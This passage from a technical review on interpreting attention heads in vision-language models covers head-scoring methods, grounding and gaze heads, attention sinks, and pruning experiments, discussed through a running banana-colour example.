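A more basic limitation, as Kervadec and colleagues warn, is that the k-number measures how concentrated a head's attention is, but not where it is directed. A head can have the same low k-number for two inputs while attending to different objects. If the row for "banana" puts 95% of its attention on the bowl, its k-number is as low as if that 95% were on the banana.

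### Attention to the image or to one object

To take the target into account, one can add up the attention that goes to it. For a head $h$, a set of rows $R$ and a set of target items $T$, the attention mass is

$$M_h(R,T)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in T}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

The result is the share of attention that goes to the whole image if $T$ contains every image item, or to the banana if $T$ contains only the banana's boxes or patches.

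Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made early use of the first version in *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* They studied models that have to choose an answer to a question about a film scene, then a rationale for that answer. In two of these models, UNITER and VILLA, the CLS token gave much of its attention to the text of the answer and rationale and less to the objects. Text tokens as a group attended almost only to other text, especially in the rationale task, while image tokens divided their attention more evenly.

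Li and colleagues took this as evidence of language bias, and their accuracy results partly support this. UNITER's accuracy on rationales fell from 76.9% to 68.6% without the image and to 57.2% without the text of the question and answer. On the answer task, however, accuracy fell by 14.8 points without the image and by 15.1 without the question. The image mattered about as much as the question on that task even though it received little attention from text tokens, so a small share of attention can evidently carry a lot of useful information.

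The attention share for a whole modality also doesn't help with the VL-Transformer's vl heads, where the image share is always 100%. The attention mass on one object is more useful. VisQA has a simple version of this measure that lets users click a cell in an attention map to keep only the heads where the weight between that word and that object is above a threshold. All six experts named the attention maps and their interactions as VisQA's most useful feature.

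In a decoder model, the attention mass on an object shows how much a head draws on it, but a second figure is needed to show how selective the head is within the image. Suppose the image has 576 patches and the banana covers 24 of them. The final token gives 90% of its attention to text and 10% to the image, including 6% to the banana's patches. The mass on the banana is only 0.06, but the banana receives 60% of the attention within the image while covering 4% of its area, which is about 14 times what an even spread would give.

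### Head attribution

Scoring heads by attention assumes that a head matters more if it gives more attention to the image. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in ten decoder models. Each model had to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and the test used 200 photographs for which the model had answered correctly.

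Kim and colleagues first blocked image information from reaching one head at a time, replacing what the head received from the image with average values. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit, the score the model assigns to a word before converting scores into probabilities. They suspected that the information was spread over many heads, and that other heads made up for the blocked one.

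Their alternative, head attribution, disables many heads at once in varying combinations. A vector $x$ records which heads are intact (1) and which are disabled (0). They rescale the logit so that it is 0 with all heads disabled and 1 with all intact, and then fit a linear model:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Each coefficient in $\theta$ estimates how much one head contributes.

A hypothetical case with two heads shows why this works better. Suppose both heads carry the banana's identity and either one is enough for the correct answer. The logit is 0 if both are disabled and 1 otherwise. Disabling either head alone changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear fit to all four combinations of enabled and disabled heads gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, so it identifies both, although it explains only two thirds of the variance because their effects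 are not additive.

In the real models, the linear fit explained more than 77% of the variance on average. Kim and colleagues then restored heads in order of their coefficients and counted how many it took to bring the logit back to 0.8. Head attribution needed fewer heads than ranking them by image attention, by single-head tests or at random. When they instead disabled the highest-ranked heads, they needed far more to push the logit below 0.2. A small group of heads can therefore be enough to produce the answer, even though many others could replace them.

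The coefficients did not correlate significantly with the share of attention that a head gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little. Most of the important heads were in the middle and later layers. The pattern of coefficients stayed similar across nine other prompts for the same task, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

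Kim and colleagues applied the same method to image tokens, where attention tracked contribution more closely. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation between a token's attention and its contribution was 0.70. Only some of the main object's patches contributed, along with a few in the background. High attention mass on the banana's patches is therefore reasonable evidence that they matter, but low mass does not rule out that information about the banana came through a background patch.

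These results concern one simple task, and the method takes a lot of compute because every combination of disabled heads requires another run of the model. The coefficients also mean little if the model outputs "yellow" regardless of the image. Disabling all the heads' access to the image then barely changes the logit for "yellow", so the rescaling divides by a number close to zero. That small change would itself suggest bias, but a user could find it with two runs, without scoring any heads.

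### Heads that distinguish kinds of task

A head can also be scored by what its output reveals about the task. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, built a dataset called CogVision for this purpose. They had GPT-4.1 break complex questions into steps, and people checked the results. The final set has 1,409 questions and 5,744 steps, each labelled with one of eight functions:

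- Three functions mainly concern vision: low-level reception (colour, shape, size), high-level reception (objects and scenes) and recall of visual knowledge.
- Five mainly concern language: extracting information, recalling knowledge, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

For each step, Jiang and colleagues averaged each head's output over the most important tokens of the model's answer. They added the average output of the head's layer and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell one function from the other seven. The probe's accuracy on new questions is the head's score for that function. They used only steps the model had answered correctly, with equal numbers from the target function and the others, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

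In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads exceeded 90% accuracy across the eight functions combined. About 2% did so for high-level visual reception, about 2% for mathematics, and below 1% for each of the other functions. Of the selected heads in this model, 18% served more than one function. High-scoring heads were similarly rare in five other models.

To test whether the models needed these heads, Jiang and colleagues suppressed the top 10% for each function by multiplying their outputs by a factor such as 0.001. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on inference steps was 1.3% after this suppression, compared with 85.3% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The effect was much weaker elsewhere. In the smaller Gemma model, the score for high-level visual reception was 63.5% with the selected heads suppressed and 67.6% with random ones suppressed.

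Results on other datasets were also mixed. Jiang and colleagues suppressed the high-level visual reception heads on 200 questions from OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, and the mathematics heads on 200 from Clevr-Math.

| Model | OK-VQA before (%) | OK-VQA after (%) | Clevr-Math before (%) | Clevr-Math after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
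| InternVL3-2B | 46 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 | 53 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemma, smaller | 21 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma, larger | 20 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

The paper's results do not support its claim of a significant drop across all models. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B collapsed on both datasets. On OK-VQA, the other five models changed by three points or less, and two of them improved slightly.

Jiang and colleagues strengthened the heads by shifting each one's output towards its average for correct answers and away from its average for wrong ones. The effects were small. Recall of visual knowledge rose from 88.5% to 91.7% in InternVL3-8B, and inference rose from 69.8% to 74.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Many scores did not change, and a few fell. For example, high-level visual reception in the smaller Gemma model fell from 33.9% to 31.0%.

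These tests don't address a weakness in using the probe to separate reasoning from bias exploitation. The probe identifies the kind of step, which may be recognisable from the question alone. A head's output could show that the model is answering a colour question even if "yellow" came entirely from training statistics. A high score for low-level reception makes a head a good candidate for inspection, but isn't evidence that the head took the colour from this particular banana.

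### Which rows to read in a decoder model

Every score based on attention maps depends on which rows it includes. In a decoder model, an obvious choice is the row for the final token before the answer, because the model predicts the first word of its answer there. Image information can reach that token directly, when it attends to image tokens, or through the text, when the question's tokens attend to the image and the final token then attends to them. If the information arrives through the text, the final token's row may show almost no attention to the image in any head.

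Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, determined which route a model uses through activation patching, which replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another. Take a photograph with a dog to the left of a cat, and its mirror image. They would run the model on both with the same question, then insert the question tokens' vectors from the mirrored run into the original run at every layer. The image tokens now carry "left" and the question tokens carry "right", so the answer reveals which of them the final token relied on. They report these results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

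| Task | Pictures | Answer follows the question tokens (%) | Answer follows the image tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | simple shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Recognising an object | photographs | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Relating two objects' positions | simple shapes | 98.0 | 2.0 |
| Relating two objects' positions | photographs | 91.4 | 8.6 |
| Locating one object in the picture | simple shapes | 0.0 | 100.0 |
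| Locating one object in the picture | photographs | 89.9 | 10.1 |

The model used the direct route for recognition and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. For locating an object, the route depended on the pictures, possibly because a photograph contains other objects and the model has to find the right one first. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route, but rewording the prompt without changing the task or answer format made no difference.

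Salazar and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about the routes. Those studies blocked attention and measured the loss of accuracy, which shows whether a model needs a route, but a model may normally use a route it does not need. Recognition normally relies on the direct route, yet it did not suffer when Salazar and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to the image, because the model could get the necessary information from the question tokens instead.

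The right rows to score may not be those of the question tokens or the final token alone. When Kim and colleagues asked for the main object, image information went mostly to the final token and the tokens of "ASSISTANT", the word that marks where the model's reply begins. Hardly any went to the question tokens. Letting image information flow to only three tokens at the end of the prompt preserved 97.7% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

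Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for counting in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects and answer directly. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image lowered accuracy if the block began in an early enough layer. Blocking it for the reply marker or the answer tokens made no observable difference.

When the model reasoned step by step before answering, however, blocking the answer tokens' attention to the image did reduce accuracy. With simple shapes, blocking it after the first 32 tokens of the answer still caused about two thirds of the loss caused by blocking it from the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused little. The loss also shrank once the model had written down the attributes it needed, such as the objects' colours. For a step-by-step answer, the rows to read therefore include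 those for the early part of the answer, before the model has stated the banana's colour. Osaka and colleagues add that a fall in attention to the image does not imply that the model depends less on the image.

The model probably answers the question about the banana's colour by the direct route, since Salazar and colleagues class a similar question about the colour of a square as recognition. But the switch in the location task shows that results for simple shapes may not hold for photographs. It is safer to compute the attention mass separately for the word "banana", the reply marker and the final token, because averaging over all text tokens, as the usual image-attention score does, could hide one informative row among twenty.

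### What speaks for each score

The k-number needs only the attention maps from a single run and no decision about which object matters, so it is a reasonable first filter for heads on an open question such as "What is the woman holding?" Taking the minimum over rows is preferable because it keeps a single peaked row visible.

If the user can name the relevant object, the attention mass on it is a better score. It takes no more compute and separates a head that links "banana" to the banana from one that links it to the bowl. But it requires a box or outline for the object, so it fails if the detector missed the banana. The share of attention to the whole image is cruder, but in a decoder model it quickly shows which heads attend to the image at all.

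Probing is worthwhile for someone who studies many questions of one kind, because they can train the probes once and reuse the selected heads. Head attribution gives the best evidence of which heads matter for an answer, because it measures changes in the model's output. It takes a lot of computation, so it is most practical for finding which heads carried the image's effect in a few answers that have already passed the black-frame test, where the image clearly made a difference.

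## Reading which words a head ties to which objects

VisQA displays a chosen head's attention map as a grid of cells, coloured from beige for a weight of 0 to brown for a weight of 1. In a vl head, each row is a word and each column is an object. To check whether the head linked "banana" to the banana, the user looks along the row for "banana" and sees whether the darkest cell is in the banana's column.

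The weights sum to 1 along each row but not down a column, so one object can receive a high weight from many words. The invented map below covers four of the ten tokens in "What is the color of the banana?" and an image with four objects.

| Word | Banana | Bowl | Table | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| color | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| banana | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
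| ? | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The row for "banana" gives the banana 0.80, more than any other row does, so this word and this object go together. The lamp attracts attention even from words unrelated to it. The question mark gives it 0.90, so the 0.55 from "color" is not by itself evidence of a link. The user can notice this only by comparing a cell with the rest of its column. The CLS row is also worth checking, because the model builds its answer there.

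When the user hovers over a cell, row or column, VisQA draws the object's box on the image and shows the detector's label. Clicking on a cell filters the heads, so that those in which the cell is strong keep their size while the others shrink and fade. A user can therefore start from a link that the question requires, such as the one between the word "banana" and the banana in the image, and search for the heads that make it.

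Users can also click on a whole row or column, and VisQA then combines its weights by taking their minimum, median or maximum. For a word's row, only the maximum makes sense, because if nearly all the row's attention is on one of 36 objects, the minimum and median are both close to zero.

Jaunet and colleagues had their six experts read such maps for the question "Is the person wearing shorts?" In an lv head of the first cross-modal layer, where the rows are objects, the box labelled "shorts" attended strongly to the word "shorts". Boxes labelled "woman", "shirt", "shoe" and "leg" attended to "person". All six concluded that the model had correctly picked out the objects it needed. One added that without a good link in this layer, the model "might exploit dataset biases".

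### Subtracting two questions

VisQA can also subtract one attention map from another. Jaunet and colleagues asked "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" about the same photograph and compared the two maps of an lv head in the second cross-modal layer. The box around a blue train attended to the colour word when it was "blue" but not when it was "red", and the other boxes also attended to the word only when it matched their colour.

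For object $i$ and word $j$, the difference is

$$D_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}^{\text{second question}}-\alpha_{ij}^{\text{first question}}$$

VisQA colours the entries of $D$ from dark blue for −1 to brown for 1. Each row of $D$ is the difference between two rows that sum to 1, so it sums to 0. If the train's weight on the colour word falls by 0.6, its weights on other words must rise by 0.6 in total, and those rises need no separate explanation.

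Subtraction removes whatever the head does regardless of the colour word, including any attention drawn by an object like the lamp. The photograph and the other words stay the same, so the changed word must have caused the difference. The train comparison is therefore better evidence than a single heat map. Subtraction works only if the questions differ in just a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns don't line up.

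Matching colours is only part of the task. A head that does this would link "blue" to a blue sign as readily as to a blue train, so the model must also identify which box is the train. Because this is an lv head, a later vl head must then pass its match on to the answer.

### The knife that the detector missed

Jaunet and colleagues examined the knife question in detail. The noisy model, which receives the detector's objects, was more than 95% confident that the knife was in the top part of the photo, even though the correct answer to 67% of similar questions is "no".

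The detector had missed the knife, so they read the row for "knife" in the vl heads to see which objects the model had linked to the word instead. One head spread its attention over many objects, mostly fruit, and no other head made a more promising link. This explains why the model could not answer properly, but not why it was so confident. With no information about the knife, a well-calibrated model would have given "yes" a probability of about 33%.

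Next, they loaded the oracle model, which receives human-annotated objects, including the knife. One of its vl heads linked the word "knife" to the knife. The transfer model starts from the oracle model's weights but receives detected objects. It linked the word to two boxes labelled as handles, both parts of the only knife in the picture, and correctly answered "no".

The handles make it less clear that the detector was to blame. The noisy model also receives detected objects, so it presumably received the same two boxes. The missing "knife" label made no difference to either model, because the transformer receives only an object's appearance vector and the position of its box. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the vectors for a handle and a knife are similar enough for the transfer model to use the handle as a substitute for the knife. If so, the noisy model received usable evidence but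 failed to match it to the word "knife".

The transfer model's correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning, because "no" is also the usual answer. Only the attention map suggests that the model did more than guess. To reason its way to the answer, the model must both find the handles and work out that they are in the lower half of the photo. A user could test this by asking "Is the knife in the bottom part of the photo?", which a model that answers "no" to every question of this kind would get wrong.

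Searching for a link also makes it easier to find one by chance. Heads in a layer have no fixed order, so the same job can fall to different heads in different models, and Jaunet and colleagues had to search all the heads of a layer. Suppose each of the four vl heads in a layer gave its highest weight in the "knife" row to a random one of the 36 objects. The chance that at least one would pick either handle is

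$$1-\left(\tfrac{34}{36}\right)^4\approx 0.20$$

For all 20 vl heads, it is about 0.68. The transfer model's head linked the word to both handles, which is less likely to be an accident, but it is still worth checking the same head on other photographs of knives.

An attention map can also suggest that an answer came from something other than reasoning or a reliance on common answers. In the hair-dryer example, where the model answered "remote-control", most vl heads linked "holding" most strongly to boxes labelled "hands", as the question requires. Early vl heads also linked "holding" and "woman" to boxes labelled "television" and "knob". The model may have inferred a remote control from these objects because the detector had missed the hair dryer.

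### Counting links over a whole dataset

To find out whether a head makes such links regularly, researchers count them over many images. *VisualBERT* (2019), which introduced an early single-stream model, reports how often each head links a phrase to the right region of a photograph. *One does not fit all!* (2022) writes out the rule, following later work by Liunian Harold Li and colleagues, who built VisualBERT. A head grounds a phrase correctly if

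$$\arg\max_{i\in I}\ a_{t\to i}\ \in\ I_g$$

Here $t$ is the last token of the phrase, $I$ is the set of image tokens, and $I_g$ contains those that overlap the correct box. The head's accuracy is the share of phrases for which this holds.

The count leaves out phrases with an empty $I_g$, so it would skip any object that no box overlaps. Yet a missed object is a likely reason for a model to fall back on common answers.

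A head can also score well while paying little attention to the image. *VisualBERT* gives the example of a head that puts 90% of its attention on text and only 10% on image regions. The head still counts as accurate because most of that 10% falls on the correct region. The paper marks heads that put less than 20% of their attention on the image so that readers can identify them.

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) found that a few heads captured links between words and image regions much better than the rest. In a single-stream model, some of these heads linked both words to regions and regions to words. Cao and colleagues also tested for links spread over several heads by training a linear classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads to decide whether a phrase and a region belong together.

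In *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks* (2019), Kervadec and colleagues had already tried to strengthen these links by adding a training objective that rewards the model for matching words to objects. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% on GQA and by 1.0 to 1.4 points on NLVR2, which tests statements about photographs. The NLVR2 gains were similar on two subsets of the data, which Kervadec and colleagues took as a sign that the improvement did not come from bias. The result shows that learning to match words to objects helps a model answer questions, but not that the model used a match for any particular answer.

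### Links between words and image regions in decoder models

In a decoder model, a head can link a word to a group of image patches. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues looked for what they called localization heads, which give the image a lot of attention and concentrate it in one place. The attention maps of just three of these heads were enough to draw a box or outline around the object a phrase refers to, without further training.

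A good outline shows that the object's location can be read from these heads, but not that the model depends on them. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by disabling heads. They gave a model an image and a phrase and had it write the coordinates of the object's box. They scored each head by how much attention went from the output tokens to the patches inside the correct box, and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

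Disabling the top 20 heads (1.7% to 2.6% of the total) lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on one benchmark was 7.5% with these heads disabled and 86.0% with 20 random heads disabled. The model still wrote well-formed coordinates, but for the wrong place. The effect appeared in all eleven models Park and colleagues tested.

The choice of which attention rows to score mattered most. Scoring the output tokens' attention identified more important heads than scoring the prompt words' attention. For this task, a user who looks only at the row for the object's name, as in VisQA, could miss the heads the answer depends on. Five to ten examples with known boxes identified nearly the same heads as 200 did.

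Park and colleagues then disabled the same heads while testing on ordinary questions. The test closest to the banana question is VAW, which covers attributes such as colour.

| Model | Accuracy on VAW (%) | Without 20 random heads (%) | Without the top 20 retrieval heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 63.7 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.1 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
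| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6 | 72.0 | 54.4 |

Heads found on a box-drawing task thus also matter for questions about attributes. But without these heads, the models still answered between 40% and 55% of the questions correctly. Other heads may have supplied the evidence, or the models may have relied on which attributes are usual for an object. Either would let a model answer "yellow" for a banana after losing its main way of locating it.

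Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, changed where heads attend instead of disabling them. They used comic strips with six panels and asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in each panel in turn. Their score for a head is

$$\text{GazeScore}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the final token of the prompt gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head scores well only if its attention moves with the question. One that always attends to the first panel gets at most 1/6.

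Gandikota and Bau took the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads and moved all their image attention to one panel. They then asked the model about the main event in the strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Doing the same to random heads had no such effect, and doing it to all heads made the output incoherent. Localization heads redirected the answer less well, probably because a head can concentrate on one region regardless of the question.

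The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When the heads were directed to one object's box, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases when asked what was there, compared with 25.9% when other heads were directed to the box.

Some models lack heads of this kind. The highest redirection rate was 8.3% in Bunny-3B and 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where other heads reached 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA family has no comparable mechanism, but this seems too strong for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which reached 39.0% against 13.8% for other heads. They suggest that gaze heads develop when the image encoder is trained together with the language model, but they have not tested this in a controlled comparison.

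Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced how a vision-language model links a word in the question to the image region it refers to. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. A question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on two different strips with different questions and copied parts of one run into the other.

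Sixteen "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 matched the shape's name to its panel. When Gandikota and colleagues copied these heads' outputs at that word, the model switched to the panel from the other run in 85.9% of cases, but still gave the letter printed there in its own image. Copying the outputs of random heads did this in at most 0.1%. Further tests separated the two sides of the match:

- Copying only the queries of eight heads transferred the request, so that the model looked for the other run's shape in its own strip (81.0%).
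- Copying only the image keys that eight heads read transferred the layout, so that the model looked for its own shape where the other strip had it (83.1%).

This is direct evidence that a head can match a word to an object by comparing a query with keys. Users of VisQA interpret a dark cell as such a match. But the evidence comes from simple drawings, and for most words in an ordinary question, nobody can define the correct region so precisely.

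### Are these links more than word statistics?

A model might link two things merely because they often occur together in its training data. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* by training small transformers from scratch. They trained the first models on transcripts of speech to children, with descriptions of the scene. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the object in the scene and one for the spoken word, so the models had to learn the link between them.

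Wu and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word. They compared contexts containing the matching object with otherwise identical contexts containing a different object. A model that relies only on the usual wording of a sentence would predict the word equally well in both.

The matching object lowered surprisal, and its advantage kept growing during training. Co-occurrence of the two tokens explained much of this advantage early on but less and less later, so simple co-occurrence cannot account for the whole link. The test does not rule out more complicated regularities.

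Some heads, called "aggregate heads", carry information from the object to the position where the model predicts the word. To qualify, a head had to direct at least 30% of its saliency along this path. Saliency is each attention weight multiplied by its effect on the training loss, so a high weight with no effect does not count. At training step 20,000, setting the outputs of about seven aggregate heads to zero raised the correct word's surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. Doing the same to matched random heads gave 4.76. If surprisal was computed with natural logarithms, removing the aggregate heads more than halved the probability of the correct word.

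Small models trained on dialogues about photographs gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues reported heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B but did not systematically test whether the model needs them. They note that a large model may store information about an object in patches outside that object. A head may therefore carry information about the banana even if its heat map misses the banana's patches.

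### Attention sinks

Some image regions receive high attention weights whatever the question. In language models, tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and line breaks, often attract a lot of attention. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) extended the idea to image tokens under the name visual attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes visual sinks as drawing attention away from the objects that matter.

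Attention sinks can dominate a heat map. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares ten models, each at the layer where the effect peaks. Sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in seven of the models, and at most 12% in the other three. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they took 66%. If the patches showing the banana received 20% of that model's attention within the image, they would look unimportant beside the sinks, even though they would hold 59% of the attention outside the sinks.

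The same paper traces visual sinks to the language model rather than to the picture. Gemma-4 shows one way they can arise. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, and the question is too far from the usual text sink to reach it. Image tokens take a large share of the attention in those layers, but not in the layers where the text sink is within reach.

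A vl head in the VL-Transformer could have a similar problem, because its weights must go to some object even when none is relevant. In the hair-dryer example, a vl head linked the box labelled "hand" to CLS, "is", the question mark and SEP. "Is" and a question mark have no particular connection with hands, so the box may have been acting as a sink, although one expert thought that the model had "correctly transferred the context of the question". Asking a different question about the same image would help test this, because a sink should keep its high weights.

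### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, including how much the output changed when they removed the word. For many inputs, they also constructed very different weights that left the output almost unchanged, so neither set of weights can be presented as the reason for that output.

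Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed. A real model must produce its attention weights for all inputs with the same parameters, so it has much less freedom to vary them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to give similar outputs with different attention weights. They succeeded, but a simpler network performed worse with these weights than with the original ones. They also pointed out that an explanation can be worth having even if others are possible.

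Both papers allow for case-by-case testing. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed replacing learned attention weights with uniform ones, and on some tasks this made little difference to accuracy. On those tasks, a heat map of the weights can hardly explain the model's success. VisQA's pruning makes the same replacement in individual heads.

Work on decoder models supports using attention cautiously. Gandikota and colleagues selected 32 gaze heads by the effect of changing them and compared them with the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had selected by attention. Copying the queries of the 32 heads moved the answer to the intended panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100. Twenty-three of the 32 were also among the 100. Selecting heads by attention had thus found most of the important ones, along with many that mattered less for this task.

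### When the model finds the banana and still answers "yellow"

The experiment with shapes and letters shows how a head can link a word to the correct object without passing on the property that the question asks about. When the binding heads read their values from the other image, which had different letters, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. These heads passed on the correct panel's location but not its letter, which the gaze heads fetched later. A heat map of a binding head would show a perfect link between "star" and the star's panel, but it would not show whether the model had read the letter.

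A missing link can also mislead. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads' attention to the image, the model still gave the correct letter in 88.2% of cases, because earlier tokens in the prompt had also picked up information from the image. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they blocked both routes. Reasoning may require a link somewhere in the model, but that link need not be in the row a user opens.

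Information can also reach the model's internal state but have little influence on its answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* using pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to count the legs or other parts. It answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the edited image.

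They trained probes to predict the count from the model's internal state at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar count, a probe at some intermediate layer had assigned more than 50% probability to the true count. For the 7B model, the figure was 62.5%. So in about half of the 3B model's failures, evidence for the true count was available inside the model, and the familiar count became dominant in later layers.

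Zhou and colleagues also copied the final prompt token's state from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary image, one layer at a time. They measured, in logits, how far this moved the model's preference from the familiar count towards the true one.

| Where they copied the state | Average shift towards the true count |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
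| After layer 27 | 0.223 |
| At the final layer | 0.301 |

About half of the total shift appeared during a single attention step. Even the full shift was small, which fits the model's failure to change its answers.

The small effect in earlier layers is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues replaced the state of only one token, so later layers could still draw on the ordinary image through the other tokens and overwrite the change. The evidence may also have influenced other parts of the model before it reached the final token. They ran this copying test only on the 3B model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, they found a correlation between changes in the probes' predictions and changes in the answer, mainly in late layers.

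For the banana question, these results mean that a user should check more than whether a head links the word to the banana. If the banana is green, a probe for colour could show whether the model's state contains "green", and copying that state into a run with a yellow banana could show whether it affects the answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much visual detail models need by blurring images in seven steps. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, between 28.7% and 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step, depending on the model. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct.

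The RePOPE figures may make the models look less sensitive to the image than they are. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever it cannot make out the object. Its correct "no" answers would stay the same however much the image was blurred, even though the model was responding sensibly to the loss of detail. Blur is also a poor test for questions about colour. A blurred banana is still a yellow patch, so a model that keeps answering "yellow" may be relying on the colour still visible in the image.

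## Pruning and masking heads to test whether the model uses them

Researchers have four main ways of changing a head to test whether an answer depends on it, and the results mean different things.

### Four ways to change a head

The four interventions change the row for "banana" in the invented example from the first section as follows.

| Change to the head | Banana | Bowl | Table | What reaches the word | Question the test answers |
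|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | Mostly the banana's value | |
| Pruning | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | A plain average of the three values | Does the model need this head to select? |
| Ablation | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | Nothing, because the output is set to zero | Does the model need anything from this head? |
| Masking the banana | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | A mixture of bowl and table | Does the model need what this head takes from the banana? |
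| Steering towards the bowl | 0 | 1 | 0 | The bowl's value | Can this head redirect the answer? |

Pruning, the method built into VisQA, leaves the most information in place, so a model can still perform well after it even if it uses the head. Ablation removes the average too, but some of the damage may occur because an output of exactly zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

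Researchers mask tokens by subtracting a very large number from their attention scores before the softmax. In a decoder model they usually mask all the image tokens, and the head's attention moves to the text. This does not work in a vl head, which has no text to attend to, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the weights unchanged.

Papers use these names differently. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), a study of language models, defines pruning as setting a head's output to zero, which is ablation in the table above. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes an ablation that multiplies a head's weight matrices by a small factor. Multiplying the query or key matrix by 0.001 turns attention scores of 3, 1 and 0 into 0.003, 0.001 and 0, so all three attention weights end up within 0.001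 of one third, which is pruning in VisQA's sense. Shrinking the value matrix instead brings the head's output close to zero.

A head may matter even if pruning or masking it changes nothing, because another head can supply the same information. Kim and colleagues therefore disabled 75% of heads at a time. When they varied that share from 12.5% to 87.5%, disabling more than half of the heads produced better rankings, meaning that fewer top-ranked heads were enough to restore or remove the answer.

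### Pruning the oracle model by type of head

In 2021, Kervadec and colleagues pruned the oracle model one type of head at a time. They measured accuracy on GQA's validation questions.

| Heads pruned | VisQA's names | Number of heads | Accuracy (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 91.5 | |
| Language (L) | lang, ll | 56 | 37.9 | 53.6 |
| Vision (V) | vis, vv | 40 | 91.4 | 0.1 |
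| L←V | vl | 20 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| V←L | lv | 20 | 68.1 | 23.4 |

The head counts include the ll and vv heads of the cross-modal layers under "language" and "vision", as the paper's notation suggests. If this reading is correct, the language row covers nearly three times as many heads as either cross-modal row, which makes the sizes of the drops hard to compare.

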